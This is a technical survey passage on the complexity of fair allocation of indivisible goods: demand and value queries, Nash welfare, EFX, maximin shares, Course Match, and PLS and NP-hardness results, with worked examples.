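$$\min \ q + \sum_g p_g x_g \quad \text{such that} \quad v(S) - \sum_{g \in S} p_g \le q \ \text{ for every bundle } S.$$

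The constraints require that no bundle has a surplus above q. A demand query returns a bundle with the largest surplus, so if that surplus is at most q, every bundle meets the constraint. Dobzinski and colleagues use this check to solve their relaxation, replacing 2^m checks with one query.

Suppose an agent in the running example has half of each good. If every price is 3, the demand query returns {b, c}, which is worth 14 and costs 6, so q must be at least 8. Her half shares cost 6 in total, so no mix can be worth more than 8 + 6 = 14. Pricing each good at its value gives a tighter bound. No bundle then has a positive surplus, so q can be 0, and the half shares cost 13.5. The mix of half {a, d} and half {b, c} is worth exactly 13.5, so it is optimal.

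To find such prices, an algorithm repeatedly proposes prices and a q, and makes a demand query. If the returned bundle has a surplus above q, its constraint rules out that proposal and a whole region of others. Standard methods need only polynomially many proposals, and the returned bundles are enough to build a near-optimal solution to the original program, with every other bundle given a fraction of 0.

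### From fractions to whole bundles

The fractions still have to be converted into an allocation. Each agent can start by drawing one bundle at random, using her fractions as probabilities, but the drawn bundles can overlap. For XOS agents, it is enough that each agent keeps each good in her bundle with at least some constant probability, because an additive function accounts for the bundle's value good by good. This condition is not enough for subadditive agents in general.

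MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*, explain a solution based on scores. Suppose all agents but one have given scores to the goods in their bundles, and the highest score wins each good. The last agent has drawn bundle A. She simulates a fresh draw for all the others, and gives each good in A the highest simulated score plus 1. She then wins at least the set R₁ of goods in A for which the simulated top score is no lower than the real one. Let R₂ be the goods in A for which the real top score is no lower than the simulated one. Together the two sets cover A, so subadditivity gives

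$$v(R_1) + v(R_2) \ge v(A).$$

The real and simulated scores come from the same distribution, so R₁ and R₂ have the same average value. The agent therefore keeps at least half of A's value on average. The paper's scoring rule extends this guarantee to all agents at once in polynomial expected time. The goal is a high sum of values, and Uriel Feige had already found a rounding method for this goal with nearly the same guarantee in 2006.

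Nash welfare is zero if a single agent gets nothing, so a good average is not enough. Dobzinski and colleagues therefore apply Feige's method repeatedly. In each round, a constant fraction of the remaining agents do reasonably well and leave with a random part of the goods they won, and the others try again with what is left. A few agents may end up with little. If half the agents get half of their target, a quarter get a quarter, an eighth get an eighth and so on, the geometric mean falls by a factor of only 4. The algorithm handles goods that are very valuable on their own separately, matching them to agents at the start and rematching them at the end.

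The fractional program itself can greatly overestimate the value that the worst-off agent can get. In an example by Chen and colleagues, there are ten rows of ten goods. Each row has nine agents who each want any one good from that row, which is worth 1 to them. One more agent values a bundle at a tenth of the largest number of goods it contains from a single row. With fractions, she can hold a tenth of every full row, each row agent can hold a tenth of every good in her row, and all 91 agents get a value of 1. With whole goods, the row agents need nine goods from each row, which leaves the last agent at most one good per row and a bundle worth at most 1/10 to her.

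With n agents, examples like this have a gap of about √n, the same order that Bansal and Sviridenko had already found for additive agents. Comparing an algorithm's result with this program therefore cannot prove a factor better than order √n for the worst-off agent. The effect on Nash welfare is small, because only one of the 91 agents loses anything, and a tenfold loss for her lowers the geometric mean by about 2.5%.

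### The limits of all three queries together

Chen and colleagues ruled out most of what an algorithm could gain by avoiding the linear program. They use more rows than there are goods in a row, pick one secret good at random from each row, and give the last agent an extra additive function that covers only the secret goods. The row agents still leave her at most one good per row. If those are the secret goods, they are worth 1/5 to her. If an algorithm picks them without information about which goods are secret, they are almost certainly worth less than 2/L, where L is the number of goods in a row.

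This time prices do not expose the secret. The secret function puts much less on each good than the row functions do, so at any uniform price a full row has the larger surplus. An algorithm could try to favour the secret goods with lower prices, but it does not know which ones they are. For the secret function to win a demand query, the secret goods would have to contribute at least five times as much surplus as random goods do on average. The chance of this is so small that polynomially many queries are almost certain to fail. The same calculation covers value and XOS queries. (When several answers to a query are correct, the proof lets the oracle give one that reveals nothing, since a guarantee has to hold for every correct oracle.)

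Therefore, even an algorithm that can make polynomially many value, demand and XOS queries cannot guarantee the worst-off agent an approximation factor better than order √(n/ln n). For a million agents and a trillion queries, the construction rules out guaranteeing even a tenth of the optimum. Apart from constants, this limit and the O(√n) algorithm differ by a factor of √(ln n), which is less than 4 for a million agents.

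Chen and colleagues show that even with two subadditive agents, approximating the maximum Nash welfare, or the best possible value for the worst-off agent, to within a factor better than 2 takes $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{m})}$ demand queries, a number exponential in √m. They derive this from a construction by Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, who studied how many bits two agents must exchange. A bound on bits also applies to any new type of query with short questions and answers. Barman and colleagues used the same kind of argument to show that, for XOS agents, guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best Nash welfare takes exponentially many demand and XOS queries.

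### Who answers the query

All these counts treat a demand query as one step. In the running example, with every price at 3, answering the query means finding {b, c} and its surplus of 8. Subtracting the prices from the values gives a list of surpluses.

| Good | Size | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6 |
| b | 5 | 4 |
| c | 5 | 4 |
| d | 4 | 1 |

The task is to choose goods with a total size of at most 10 and the highest possible total in the last column, which is another knapsack problem. Goods b and c give 8, and a and d give 7. The same solver can answer value, demand and XOS queries for this agent, so demand queries add no new kind of difficulty.

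A demand query can't be fundamentally easier to answer than a value query, because demand queries can simulate value queries. To find a bundle's value, the algorithm prices the goods outside it so high that the agent won't buy them. It then makes all but one of the bundle's goods free and searches for the price at which the agent drops the remaining good. That price is the amount the good adds to the value of the others. For {a, b, c, d}, the agent keeps b up to a price of 1, because adding b to the other three goods raises the value from 13 to 14. The algorithm then removes that good and repeats the search on the smaller bundle until no goods are left. The sum of these amounts is the bundle's value.

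For some valuations, value queries are enough to answer demand queries. An agent has a gross substitutes valuation if raising some prices never makes her drop a good whose price has stayed the same. These valuations are a subclass of the submodular ones, and a greedy rule answers their demand queries. The rule starts with no goods, repeatedly adds the good that most increases value minus price, and stops when no good increases it. With 60 goods, this takes at most 1,830 value queries. The agent with caps on paintings, pianos and chairs and the groups that share out flats among their members all have gross substitutes valuations.

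The budget agent's preferences violate gross substitutes. At a price of 3 for each good, she wants {b, c}, which gives her a surplus of 8. If the price of b rises to 5, that surplus falls to 6 while {a, d} still gives 7, so she drops c although its price has not changed. The greedy rule also fails for her. At the original prices it takes a, then d, and stops with a surplus of 7.

Demand queries are harder to answer for submodular valuations in general, even when values are trivial to compute. In the radio licence example, a set of licences is worth the number of people it reaches. Suppose there are 3k people, each licence reaches exactly three of them, and each costs 2. A set of s licences reaches at most 3s people and at most 3k, so its surplus is at most s and at most 3k − 2s. The surplus can therefore be k only if the set consists of k licences that reach everyone without overlap. Deciding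 whether such a set exists is a classic NP-hard problem, and one demand query would settle it. For these agents, an algorithm that switches from value to demand queries moves an NP-hard problem into the oracle.

At most m value queries are still enough to answer an XOS query for the same agents. The method adds the goods of the bundle one at a time and credits each with the value it adds. Because of diminishing returns, the credits of the goods in any subset of the bundle add up to at most that subset's value, so the credits form a correct answer.

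### Doing without the exact answer

An algorithm may not need an exact answer to a demand query. In the dual of the program for the worst-off agent, each agent i has a number $z_i$, and the constraints require every bundle that meets her target to cost at least $z_i$. To check these constraints, the algorithm looks for a valuable bundle that costs less than $z_i$. Chen and colleagues show that a solver that finds at least a third of the possible value is enough, though the result weakens by a constant factor. For submodular agents, an algorithm by Maxim Sviridenko finds a 1 − 1/e fraction using only value queries. The O(√n) guarantee of Chen and colleagues for submodular agents therefore does not need a demand oracle, even though answering exact demand queries for such agents is NP-hard.

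A third of the optimal value can also be guaranteed for agents with budgets. The search then has two limits, one on total size and one on total price. After every good that breaks a limit on its own is discarded, and if the remaining goods can be divided into fractions, some optimal solution cuts at most two of them. The whole goods in that solution form one set within both limits, and each cut good forms another. The best of these three sets has at least a third of that solution's value. This step therefore runs in time polynomial in the length of the written input, even when the numbers have many digits.

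For general subadditive agents, Chen and colleagues' algorithm still needs demand queries, both to do this search and to find additive functions that guide the rounding.

### Course Match

*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that has answered queries much like these at full scale. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania used it to assign courses to about 1,700 students, with up to 350 courses each semester. Students report their preferences and receive nearly equal amounts of fake money. The system then searches for course prices at which the students' purchases fit the available seats.

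Each student gets the best schedule she can afford at those prices. This differs slightly from a demand query, because leftover fake money is worth nothing to her. In the running example, an agent with 6 units of fake money and a price of 3 per good could buy two goods and would again choose {b, c}. A student's schedule must also avoid clashes and respect prerequisites. With 350 courses there are about 42 billion sets of five, so the system doesn't list them. It writes each student's choice as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and passes it to a solver, although solving such programs is NP-hard in general.

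Course Match solves billions of these programs in a run. Each new set of prices requires one program per student, so with 1,700 students, a billion programs cover only about 590,000 sets of prices. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier computation as a day-long run on many powerful cloud servers working in parallel. A billion programs in a day would be about 11,600 a second.

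The new method solves the largest real cases available in under an hour on an ordinary laptop, and a variant of it is now in use. In one test it took less than a minute to find prices that matched demand to seats exactly, while the earlier commercial method had not converged after four hours. The main changes are that the new method adjusts all prices together, instead of sometimes changing one at a time, and makes tiny, carefully chosen changes to the students' budgets.

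Answering the queries and finding the prices therefore both remain hard. Even if an oracle answered every student's query in constant time, finding the prices would be complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this class. Course Match works because real cases are much easier than the worst ones, for both the solver and the price search. Its speed is good evidence about course allocation, but it doesn't establish a polynomial bound for other inputs.

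### Settling the question class by class

If a polynomial-time algorithm can answer demand queries for a given class of preferences, the stronger queries save work. The algorithms for Nash welfare and the worst-off agent then achieve their guarantees in polynomial time from the written input. If demand queries are NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer them exactly unless P = NP. Which case applies is already known for most of the preferences discussed so far.

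| Preferences | Exact value query | Exact demand query |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on categories of goods | Easy | Easy, by the greedy rule |
| Groups sharing flats, one per member | Easy | Easy, by matching |
| Jobs with fixed times | Easy | Easy, by the method used for values |
| XOR bids | Easy | Easy, in one pass through the list |
| Radio licences with overlapping reach | Easy | NP-hard |
| Budgets with long numbers | NP-hard | NP-hard, but with an FPTAS |
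| Jobs with flexible times | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Arbitrary conflict graphs | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the rows for flats and fixed-time jobs, the program subtracts the price of each good from its value and then runs the usual method. For an XOR bid, it subtracts the cost of each listed bundle from the amount bid for it and takes the largest difference.

Budgets fall between the two outcomes. If an FPTAS finds a surplus of 7 with ε = 1/8, the true maximum is at most 7/(1 − 1/8) = 8, so setting q to 8 satisfies every constraint of the dual. In the running example with every price at 3, a solver that returned {a, d} would lead to the same bound of 14 as the exact answer {b, c}. A smaller ε brings the bound closer to the best one, and the running time stays polynomial in 1/ε. However, the Nash welfare proof by Dobzinski and colleagues assumes exact demand answers. A guarantee for budget agents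 whose valuations are given as written input would need a version of that proof that allows for the error, as Hummel's does for maximin shares.

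## Whether the difficulty lies in the queries or in the computation

Fair division can be hard because an algorithm needs too many queries to get enough information about the valuations, or because it has no fast way to find a fair allocation even when given the valuations in full. Finding an EFX allocation for two agents with the same submodular valuation is a good test case because researchers have measured both kinds of difficulty for this problem.

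### EFX as a search for a local minimum

Plaut and Roughgarden proved that two such agents always have an EFX allocation. Their proof that finding one can take exponentially many queries uses 2k + 1 goods and a valuation that depends almost entirely on the size of the bundle:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 2|S| & \text{if } |S| < k \\ 2k - p(S) & \text{if } |S| = k \\ 2k & \text{if } |S| > k \end{cases}$$

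Here p(S) is a penalty between 0 and 1 that can be chosen separately for each bundle S of k goods. The valuation is submodular for any choice of penalties, because each of the first k − 1 goods adds 2, the kth adds more than 1, the (k + 1)th adds less than 1, and the rest add nothing.

In an EFX allocation, one agent must hold k goods and the other k + 1. With a less even split, the larger bundle would still be worth 2k after losing a good, while the smaller would be worth at most 2k − 2. With this split, removing a good from the larger bundle leaves k goods, so the allocation is EFX exactly when the smaller bundle has a penalty no higher than that of any k goods from the larger one.

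This is a search problem on a graph with a node for each bundle of k goods and an edge between any two bundles that share no goods. An EFX allocation corresponds to a local minimum, a node whose penalty is no higher than any neighbour's. With five goods and k = 2, the graph has ten nodes, and {4, 5} has the neighbours {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

The search takes many queries because an adversary can make up the penalties as the algorithm asks for them, each lower than the one before. As long as the unqueried nodes stay connected, the latest node has an unqueried neighbour whose penalty could be lower, so the algorithm can't be sure of any local minimum. It has to disconnect the graph by querying every node on the border of some large set. Cutting off a small set achieves little, since the adversary can put the minimum somewhere else.

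For k = 10 there are 21 goods and 352,716 nodes. Take any set of 167,960 nodes. A node outside the set that is not adjacent to it must share a good with every bundle in the set, and by a theorem about intersecting families, there are at most 167,960 such nodes. At least 352,716 − 2 × 167,960 = 16,796 nodes outside the set are therefore adjacent to it. The full proof also covers somewhat smaller sets and gives a lower bound of 7,998 queries. By comparison, the binary search for an EF1 allocation takes about 14 queries with 21 goods.

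In general the bound is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{k}\binom{2k+1}{k},$$

and with 51 goods it already exceeds two trillion. Plaut and Roughgarden's bound for randomized algorithms is roughly the square root of this, which is still exponential.

### The same problem with a written valuation

*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) recommends the oracle model for lower bounds because bounds proved in it do not depend on how a function is represented. But such bounds cover only algorithms that access the valuation solely through queries. Goldberg and colleagues point out that Plaut and Roughgarden's bound counts the queries an algorithm needs to gather enough information, and does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that receives a description of the valuation as input.

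Suppose the 21 goods are numbered 1 to 21, and the written penalty of a bundle is the sum of its numbers divided by 1,000. Anyone who reads this rule can see without searching that {1, …, 10} has the lowest penalty among bundles of 10 goods. The adversary's penalties follow no rule, so their only description is a table with 352,716 entries.

Goldberg and colleagues proved that the written problem is PLS-complete even with a circuit that computes every value quickly. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems that David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined in 1988. Each problem comes with three polynomial-time procedures. One produces a starting solution, another scores any solution, and the third either finds a better neighbouring solution or confirms that there is none. The task is to find any solution with no better neighbour. Repeatedly moving to a better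 neighbour always leads to such a solution, but it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PLS-complete if it is in PLS and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

The EFX problem belongs to PLS because any allocation that isn't EFX can easily be improved. If the poorer agent envies the other even after some good g is removed from the other's bundle, moving g to the poorer agent raises the allocation's score. The score ranks allocations first by the value of the lower-valued bundle, then by the number of goods in it, then by the value of the other bundle, and finally by the number of goods in that one.

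The method works for any monotone valuation that two agents share, including the budget example. There, it can start with all four goods in one bundle and move a to the other. The bundles {a} and {b, c, d} are worth 9 and 14. The larger one is still worth 14 without d, so d can move next, which gives the EFX allocation {a, d} and {b, c}, with bundles worth 13 and 14. The algorithm could also have moved b instead of d. The bundle {a, b} is still worth 9, but it has more goods than {a}, so this also counts as an improvement. It leads to {a, b} and {c, d}, the less equal EFX allocation from earlier.

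If all values are whole numbers up to V, there are at most (V + 1)²(m + 1) different scores for two agents, so the search needs few queries and little computation when V is small. Both hardness results therefore need valuations with very many different values.

To prove PLS-hardness, Goldberg and colleagues start from FLIP, a problem known to be PLS-complete. Its input is a circuit that assigns a cost to every string of bits, and the task is to find a string whose cost cannot be lowered by flipping a single bit. They represent a string of k bits by a bundle of k goods out of 2k + 1. Each bit has a pair of goods, one for 1 and the other for 0, and the remaining good is spare.

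Neighbouring bundles have no good in common, so one step in the graph replaces every good in the bundle, but two steps can flip a single bit of the string. From a string's bundle, the first step goes to the spare good together with the opposite good from every pair except one. The second step returns to the original goods in those pairs and adds either good from the remaining pair. The intermediate bundle has a cost just above that of the better of the two strings it connects. All other bundles cost more, and each has a neighbour with a lower cost. Every local minimum is therefore the bundle of a string that no single flip improves.

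(The paper's formula puts the cost into an exponent, which would give some values exponentially many digits. Dividing the cost by a large enough power of two gives a suitable penalty with few digits, and the rest of the argument stays the same.)

PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. An EFX allocation always exists here and is easy to check. No problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If P = NP, a polynomial-time program could find an EFX allocation from the circuit, but the lower bound on queries would still hold.

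The same pair of results applies to epistemic EFX, a weaker standard under which the goods outside each agent's bundle can be rearranged so that she has no objection. Akrami and Rathi (2024), in *Epistemic EFX Allocations Exist for Monotone Valuations*, proved that such allocations exist for any number of agents with monotone valuations. Finding one still takes exponentially many queries and is PLS-hard, even if all agents have the same submodular valuation.

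### Where a greedy algorithm finds EFX

The problem does not arise for many submodular valuations. Goldberg and colleagues give a greedy algorithm for agents with the same valuation, which repeatedly lets the agent with the least valuable bundle take the good that adds most to it. The resulting allocation is always EFX if the valuation is "weakly well-layered", meaning that picking any number i of goods greedily from any set always gives a best bundle of i goods from that set.

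The proof takes one step. Suppose the poorest agent holds X and adds g. Because X was built greedily, no bundle of the same size within X ∪ {g} is worth more than X. Removing any good from her new bundle therefore leaves a bundle worth at most v(X), and every other agent's bundle is worth at least v(X).

All gross substitutes valuations have this property, and so do budget-additive ones, where a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values up to a cap. The running example is different because its budget limits the goods' sizes rather than their total value. Two agents with different valuations can use cut-and-choose, and only the agent who cuts needs a valuation of this kind. The algorithm uses O(m²) value queries, so it runs in polynomial time given an oracle.

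Here is a submodular valuation on which it fails.

| Bundle | Value |
|---|---|
| {a} | 11 |
| {b} or {c} | 10 |
| {d} | 16 |
| {a, b} or {a, c} | 15 |
| {b, c} | 17 |
| {a, b, c} | 18 |
| d with anything else | 18 |

One agent takes d, worth 16. The other takes a and then b, which together are worth only 15, so she also takes c. Even without a, her bundle is worth 17, so the owner of d still envies her. Choosing a early was the mistake, because b and c are worth more together than either is with a.

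### Hard divisions with easy values

Maximin shares can be hard to compute even when the values of bundles are very easy to compute. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Each good has a number, and a bundle is worth 1 if its numbers add up to at least half the total, and 0 otherwise. Computing a bundle's value takes one sum and one comparison.

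Two agents share this valuation. With the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9 from the earlier budget case, the split into {3, 9} and {5, 7} gives each agent a value of 1. With 3, 5, 7 and 11, no split is even, so one agent always gets 0. The maximin share is therefore 1 if the numbers split evenly and 0 otherwise.

An allocation that gives each agent even a millionth of her maximin share must give her the whole share, because no bundle has a value between 0 and 1. An algorithm that guaranteed any positive fraction would therefore find an even split whenever one exists, which is NP-hard. However, the example needs long numbers, because the knapsack table can find the split quickly when they are short. Its valuation is also not subadditive, because {3} and {9} are worth nothing separately and 1 together.

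Hummel adapts a proof by Li and Deng that has neither limitation. It uses 3-Partition, which is NP-hard even when all the numbers are short. Given 3n numbers with a total of nT, the problem is to decide whether they split into n triples that each add up to T. Each number becomes a good worth 1, and a set of goods is feasible if it has at most three goods and their numbers add up to at most T. All n agents share this hereditary valuation.

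With the numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, n = 2 and T = 20, the triples {6, 6, 8} and {6, 7, 7} both add up to 20, so both agents can get a value of 3. With 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 instead, any triple that contains 9 adds up to at least 21, so the agent who gets the 9 can use only two of her three goods. If she takes a fourth good to reach 3, the other agent has only two left, so the maximin share is 2.

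In general, the maximin share is 3 if the triples exist and at most 2 otherwise. An algorithm that guarantees more than 2/3 of the maximin share would therefore have to reach a value of 3 whenever 3 is possible, which would solve 3-Partition. Listing every feasible set does not remove this difficulty, even though a program can then value any bundle by going through the list, which has at most 36,050 non-empty sets for 60 goods.

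An algorithm that can access a valuation only through an oracle could learn the whole valuation by querying all these small bundles. With unlimited computation, it could then find the best division without another query, so no lower bound on queries can explain why this problem is hard.

Khot, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that, for agents with identical submodular valuations, it is NP-hard to tell whether every agent can get a value of 1 or whether the average value can be at most slightly above 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. Boehmer (2026), in *Submodular Max-Min Allocation under Identical Valuations*, notes that the worst-off agent never gets more than the average, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee all such agents more than about 63% of their maximin share. Boehmer's greedy algorithm guarantees 2/5 of the maximin share using only value queries.

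### Whether an MMS allocation exists at all

With additive valuations, nm queries reveal the agents' valuations completely. Yet deciding whether some allocation gives every agent their full maximin share is probably harder than any problem in NP. Gupta and Seetharaman proved in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᵖ-complete* (September 2026) that this problem is complete for the class Δ₂ᵖ, even with five agents.

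Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may ask an NP oracle polynomially many questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers. (This oracle answers yes-or-no questions about NP problems and is not a valuation oracle.) The MMS question is in Δ₂ᵖ because an algorithm can find each agent's maximin share by binary search, asking at each step whether she could split the goods into n bundles worth at least t each, and then ask whether some allocation gives every agent at least her share. With five agents and 60 goods whose values have up to 60 binary digits, this takes at most 66 questions per agent and one at the end, or 331 in total. Gupta and Seetharaman show that the same method works for any valuations given as circuits.

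Checking that an allocation gives an agent her maximin share is co-NP-complete, since one has to rule out every better way she could have split the goods. Guessing an allocation and then checking it would therefore not be enough.

The simpler proof of NP-hardness illustrates how the constructions work. It places 19 core goods in a five-by-five grid. Their values leave only two ways to make five good enough bundles, by rows or by columns. Two of the five agents find every column but the last slightly too small, so they can't both accept a division by columns. The other three accept the last row, but for them every other row falls short by an amount T. In a division by rows, at least two of these three must take a short row, and each needs extra goods worth T. The extra goods are worth 2T in total, so everyone can get her maximin share exactly when those goods can be split into two parts of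 equal value.

To prove the full result, Gupta and Seetharaman choose one agent's values so that her maximin share (MMS) depends on the best possible score in another NP-hard problem. Giving her that share then requires a solution with that score. In a preliminary manuscript, de Haan reports completeness with only four agents. The question is already co-NP-hard with three agents, while two additive agents always have an MMS allocation.

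### Turning query bounds into NP-hardness

Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák showed that beating the factor 1 − 1/e for the sum of submodular agents' values also takes exponentially many value queries. Shahar Dobzinski and Jan Vondrák then showed how to turn many query bounds of this type into hardness results for written valuations, in *From Query Complexity to Computational Complexity* (2012).

Suppose the goods secretly fall into two equal halves, and two agents share a valuation that depends on the fractions x and y of each half in a bundle:

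$$v = 1 - (1-x)(1-y)$$

Each secret half is worth 1, so both agents can get 1. A random half of the goods has x and y close to 1/2 and is worth about 3/4. With n agents and n secret parts, a random 1/n of the goods is worth about 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows.

A technical adjustment gives every nearly balanced bundle exactly the value it would have without the secret halves. A query about such a bundle therefore reveals nothing about the halves, and an algorithm that doesn't know them almost never finds an unbalanced bundle, which gives the query bound. A written valuation, however, apparently must contain the secret, so an algorithm could read it there.

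Dobzinski and Vondrák avoid this by hiding the secret in a logical formula that has at most one solution. An error-correcting code encodes the solution as a long string with one bit per good, and the string determines the halves. The circuit for the valuation contains the formula but not its solution. To value a bundle, the circuit runs a decoder. If the bundle is lopsided, the decoder produces a short list of candidates that includes the solution, and the circuit finds the solution by testing each candidate in the formula. It then uses the solution to compute the halves and the bundle's true value. If no candidate satisfies the formula, the circuit treats the bundle as balanced.

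Every value is therefore quick to compute, yet the circuit can be written without knowing the solution. If a fast algorithm could guarantee clearly more than 3/4 of the best sum for two agents, it would have to find a lopsided bundle whenever the formula has a solution, and the decoder would then recover that solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that a randomized procedure can reduce general formulas to formulas with at most one solution, so the fast algorithm would give randomized polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP.

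The method needs a query bound that rests on this kind of hidden symmetry, and a decoder that recovers the secret from any bundle that reveals it. It produces circuits built for the purpose, so it does not establish hardness for budgets, timetables or any other particular format. For the sum of values, it works for any fixed number of agents. Unless NP = co-NP, no such method can work for every query bound, because the EFX problem has an exponential query bound but is not NP-hard.

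### Valuations that queries can recover

For some classes of preferences, it hardly matters whether an algorithm is given an oracle or a written description, because it can work out the description from a few queries. Additive valuations are the simplest case. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, by Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, shows that the same is true of valuations given by formulas that combine goods by sums and maxima and mention each good only once.

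Suppose an heir wants either a piano, worth 10, or a desk and a lamp, worth 5 and 3. An algorithm queries every good and every pair.

| Pair | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Desk, lamp | 8 | Sum |
| Piano, desk | 10 | Maximum |
| Piano, lamp | 10 | Maximum |

The method draws an edge between two goods if the pair follows the maximum rule. The three goods are connected, so the outermost operation is a maximum. The desk and the lamp have no edge between them, so they belong together on one side of the maximum, and the formula is max(piano, desk + lamp). With 60 goods this takes 1,830 queries, far fewer than the 2⁶⁰ bundles. Zinkevich and colleagues extend the method to goods that are worth something only as a complete set, such as a flight and a hotel room.

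Maximising the sum of two agents' values is NP-hard when complete sets are allowed, even if the algorithm knows both formulas. The problem becomes easy if one agent is additive.

A valuation can also have a short description that takes exponentially many value queries to recover. Dana Angluin showed that this can happen with formulas that mention each good up to twice. Recovering a submodular valuation can take exponentially many queries too, because in the EFX construction every half-size bundle has its own penalty, which only a query about that bundle reveals. *Submodular approximation* (2008) cites a proof that polynomially many value queries are not enough even to estimate all values of a monotone submodular function to within a factor that grows more slowly than √m / ln m.

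### Counting the bits that agents exchange

A third way to measure difficulty is to count only the bits that agents send one another, not queries or computation. Each agent knows her own valuation and can compute anything she likes from it. Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division*, applied this measure to fair division.

If we count only the bits the agents exchange, EFX for two agents is easy. The first agent finds a split in which she would accept either bundle, which always exists, and announces it with one bit per good. The second agent uses one more bit to choose a bundle. With 21 goods they exchange 22 bits, although an outsider might need 7,998 value queries to find the allocation. The first agent does the work privately when she searches for the split.

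Two agents with submodular valuations may have to exchange a huge amount of information to find out whether a maximin share (MMS) allocation exists. Plaut and Roughgarden use 2k goods and valuations in which a bundle of fewer than k goods is worth 3 per good and a bundle of more than k goods is worth 3k. A bundle of exactly k goods is worth 3k if the agent likes it and 3k − 1 if she does not. Each agent likes both halves of at least one split, so both maximin shares are 3k. An MMS allocation exists only if some split gives each agent a half that she likes. Each agent can have an arbitrary list of splits that do this for her, and even a randomized protocol needs a number of bits proportional to the lists' length to find out whether the two lists share an entry. For 50 goods, that is on the order of 126 trillion bits.

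For other fairness standards, randomness can greatly reduce the communication needed. Deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists for two submodular agents takes exponentially many bits deterministically, but only on the order of m bits with randomness. Each agent lists, for every possible split, whether she would be content with her part. She is always content with at least one side of a split, so any split where both agents give the same answer yields an envy-free allocation, with the bundles swapped if both said no. The agents can search for such a split by comparing short random fingerprints of their lists and halving the range at each step. With three or more agents, the problem takes exponentially many bits even with randomness.

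### Which conclusions carry over

The measures give different results for many of these problems. The table's middle column applies when a program can compute each value quickly from the written input.

| Problem | Value queries | Computation from the written input | Bits exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFX, two agents with the same submodular valuation | Exponential | PLS-complete | At most m |
| More than 2/3 of the maximin share, identical agents, feasible sets of up to three goods | On the order of m³ | NP-hard | Polynomial |
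| Existence of an MMS allocation, additive agents | nm | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial |
| Existence of an MMS allocation, two submodular agents | Exponential | In Δ₂ᵖ | Exponential |

A problem that needs few queries may still have no fast algorithm, and one that needs many isn't necessarily NP-hard. A lower bound on communication implies a lower bound on value queries, as it does for demand queries, but for EFX a lower bound on value queries doesn't imply one on communication.

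NP-hardness for valuations written out in the input also limits oracle algorithms, provided that the values are quick to compute. A fast program can then replace the oracle, so a polynomial-time oracle algorithm would solve the NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Hummel's barrier of 2/3 and the barrier of 1 − 1/e therefore also apply to algorithms that use a valuation oracle. The argument fails when the values are hard to compute, as with budgets, because a single query can then solve an NP-hard problem.

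An algorithm for valuations written out in the input may depend on details of the description that cannot be learned from oracle queries. It can be converted into an oracle algorithm if the description can be recovered with polynomially many queries and in polynomial time. This is possible for additive valuations and the formulas of Zinkevich and colleagues, but not for submodular valuations in general.

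## How far polynomial-time guarantees fall short of what is known to exist

The best polynomial-time algorithms often guarantee well below the limit set by NP-hardness, and also less than has been proved to exist. For maximin shares, the gap depends on the class of valuation. The table separates existence results from algorithms because papers often quote them side by side. Each fraction holds for any number n of agents, whose valuations may all differ. The symbol log* n means the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. It is 4 for n = 65,536 and 5 for a million.

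| Valuations | Fraction of the MMS proved to exist | Fraction found in polynomial time | Queries | Can a program answer them from the written input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | 10/27 ≈ 0.370 | 10/27 | Value | Yes, if values are quick to compute, as for radio licences |
| XOS | 5/16 ≈ 0.313 | 1/8 = 0.125 | Demand and XOS | Yes for a short list of additive functions, but NP-hard for budgets |
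| Subadditive | More than 1/(8(1 + log* n)) | 1/n, or order 1/(√n log* n) | Value, or demand | Depends on the format, as in the rows above |

Part of the gap between these guarantees and the full maximin share is unavoidable. Christodoulou and colleagues constructed an instance in which three submodular agents cannot all get more than 2/3 of their maximin shares. For XOS agents, no guarantee above 1/2 is possible. The earlier example of four goods in overlapping pairs shows this for two agents, and Ghodsi, HajiAghayi and colleagues (2022), in *Fair allocation of indivisible goods*, give such an instance for every number of agents.

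### What any EF1 allocation guarantees

Feige and Fine (2026) point out in *Simultaneous EF1 and approximate MMS allocations for submodular valuations* that every EF1 allocation gives a subadditive agent at least 1/n of her maximin share. Each bundle she envies contains a good whose removal ends the envy. Marking one such good in each envied bundle marks at most n − 1 goods, so some part of her maximin partition contains none of them. That part is worth at most the sum of the values of all n bundles without the marked goods, and each of those is worth no more to her than her own bundle.

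Envy-cycle elimination therefore guarantees 1/n in polynomial time with value queries. For two agents this is 1/2, the most that any method can guarantee for XOS or subadditive valuations, so there is no gap. The earlier cut-and-choose method also achieves 1/2, with on the order of log m queries.

With ten agents, the fraction can be as low as 1/10. Suppose all ten have the same additive valuation, with nine goods worth 10 each and ten goods worth 1 each, so the maximin share is 10. If envy-cycle elimination gives out the small goods first, every agent gets one of them, nine agents then get a large good, and the last agent is left with a value of 1.

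### Submodular agents: moving one good at a time

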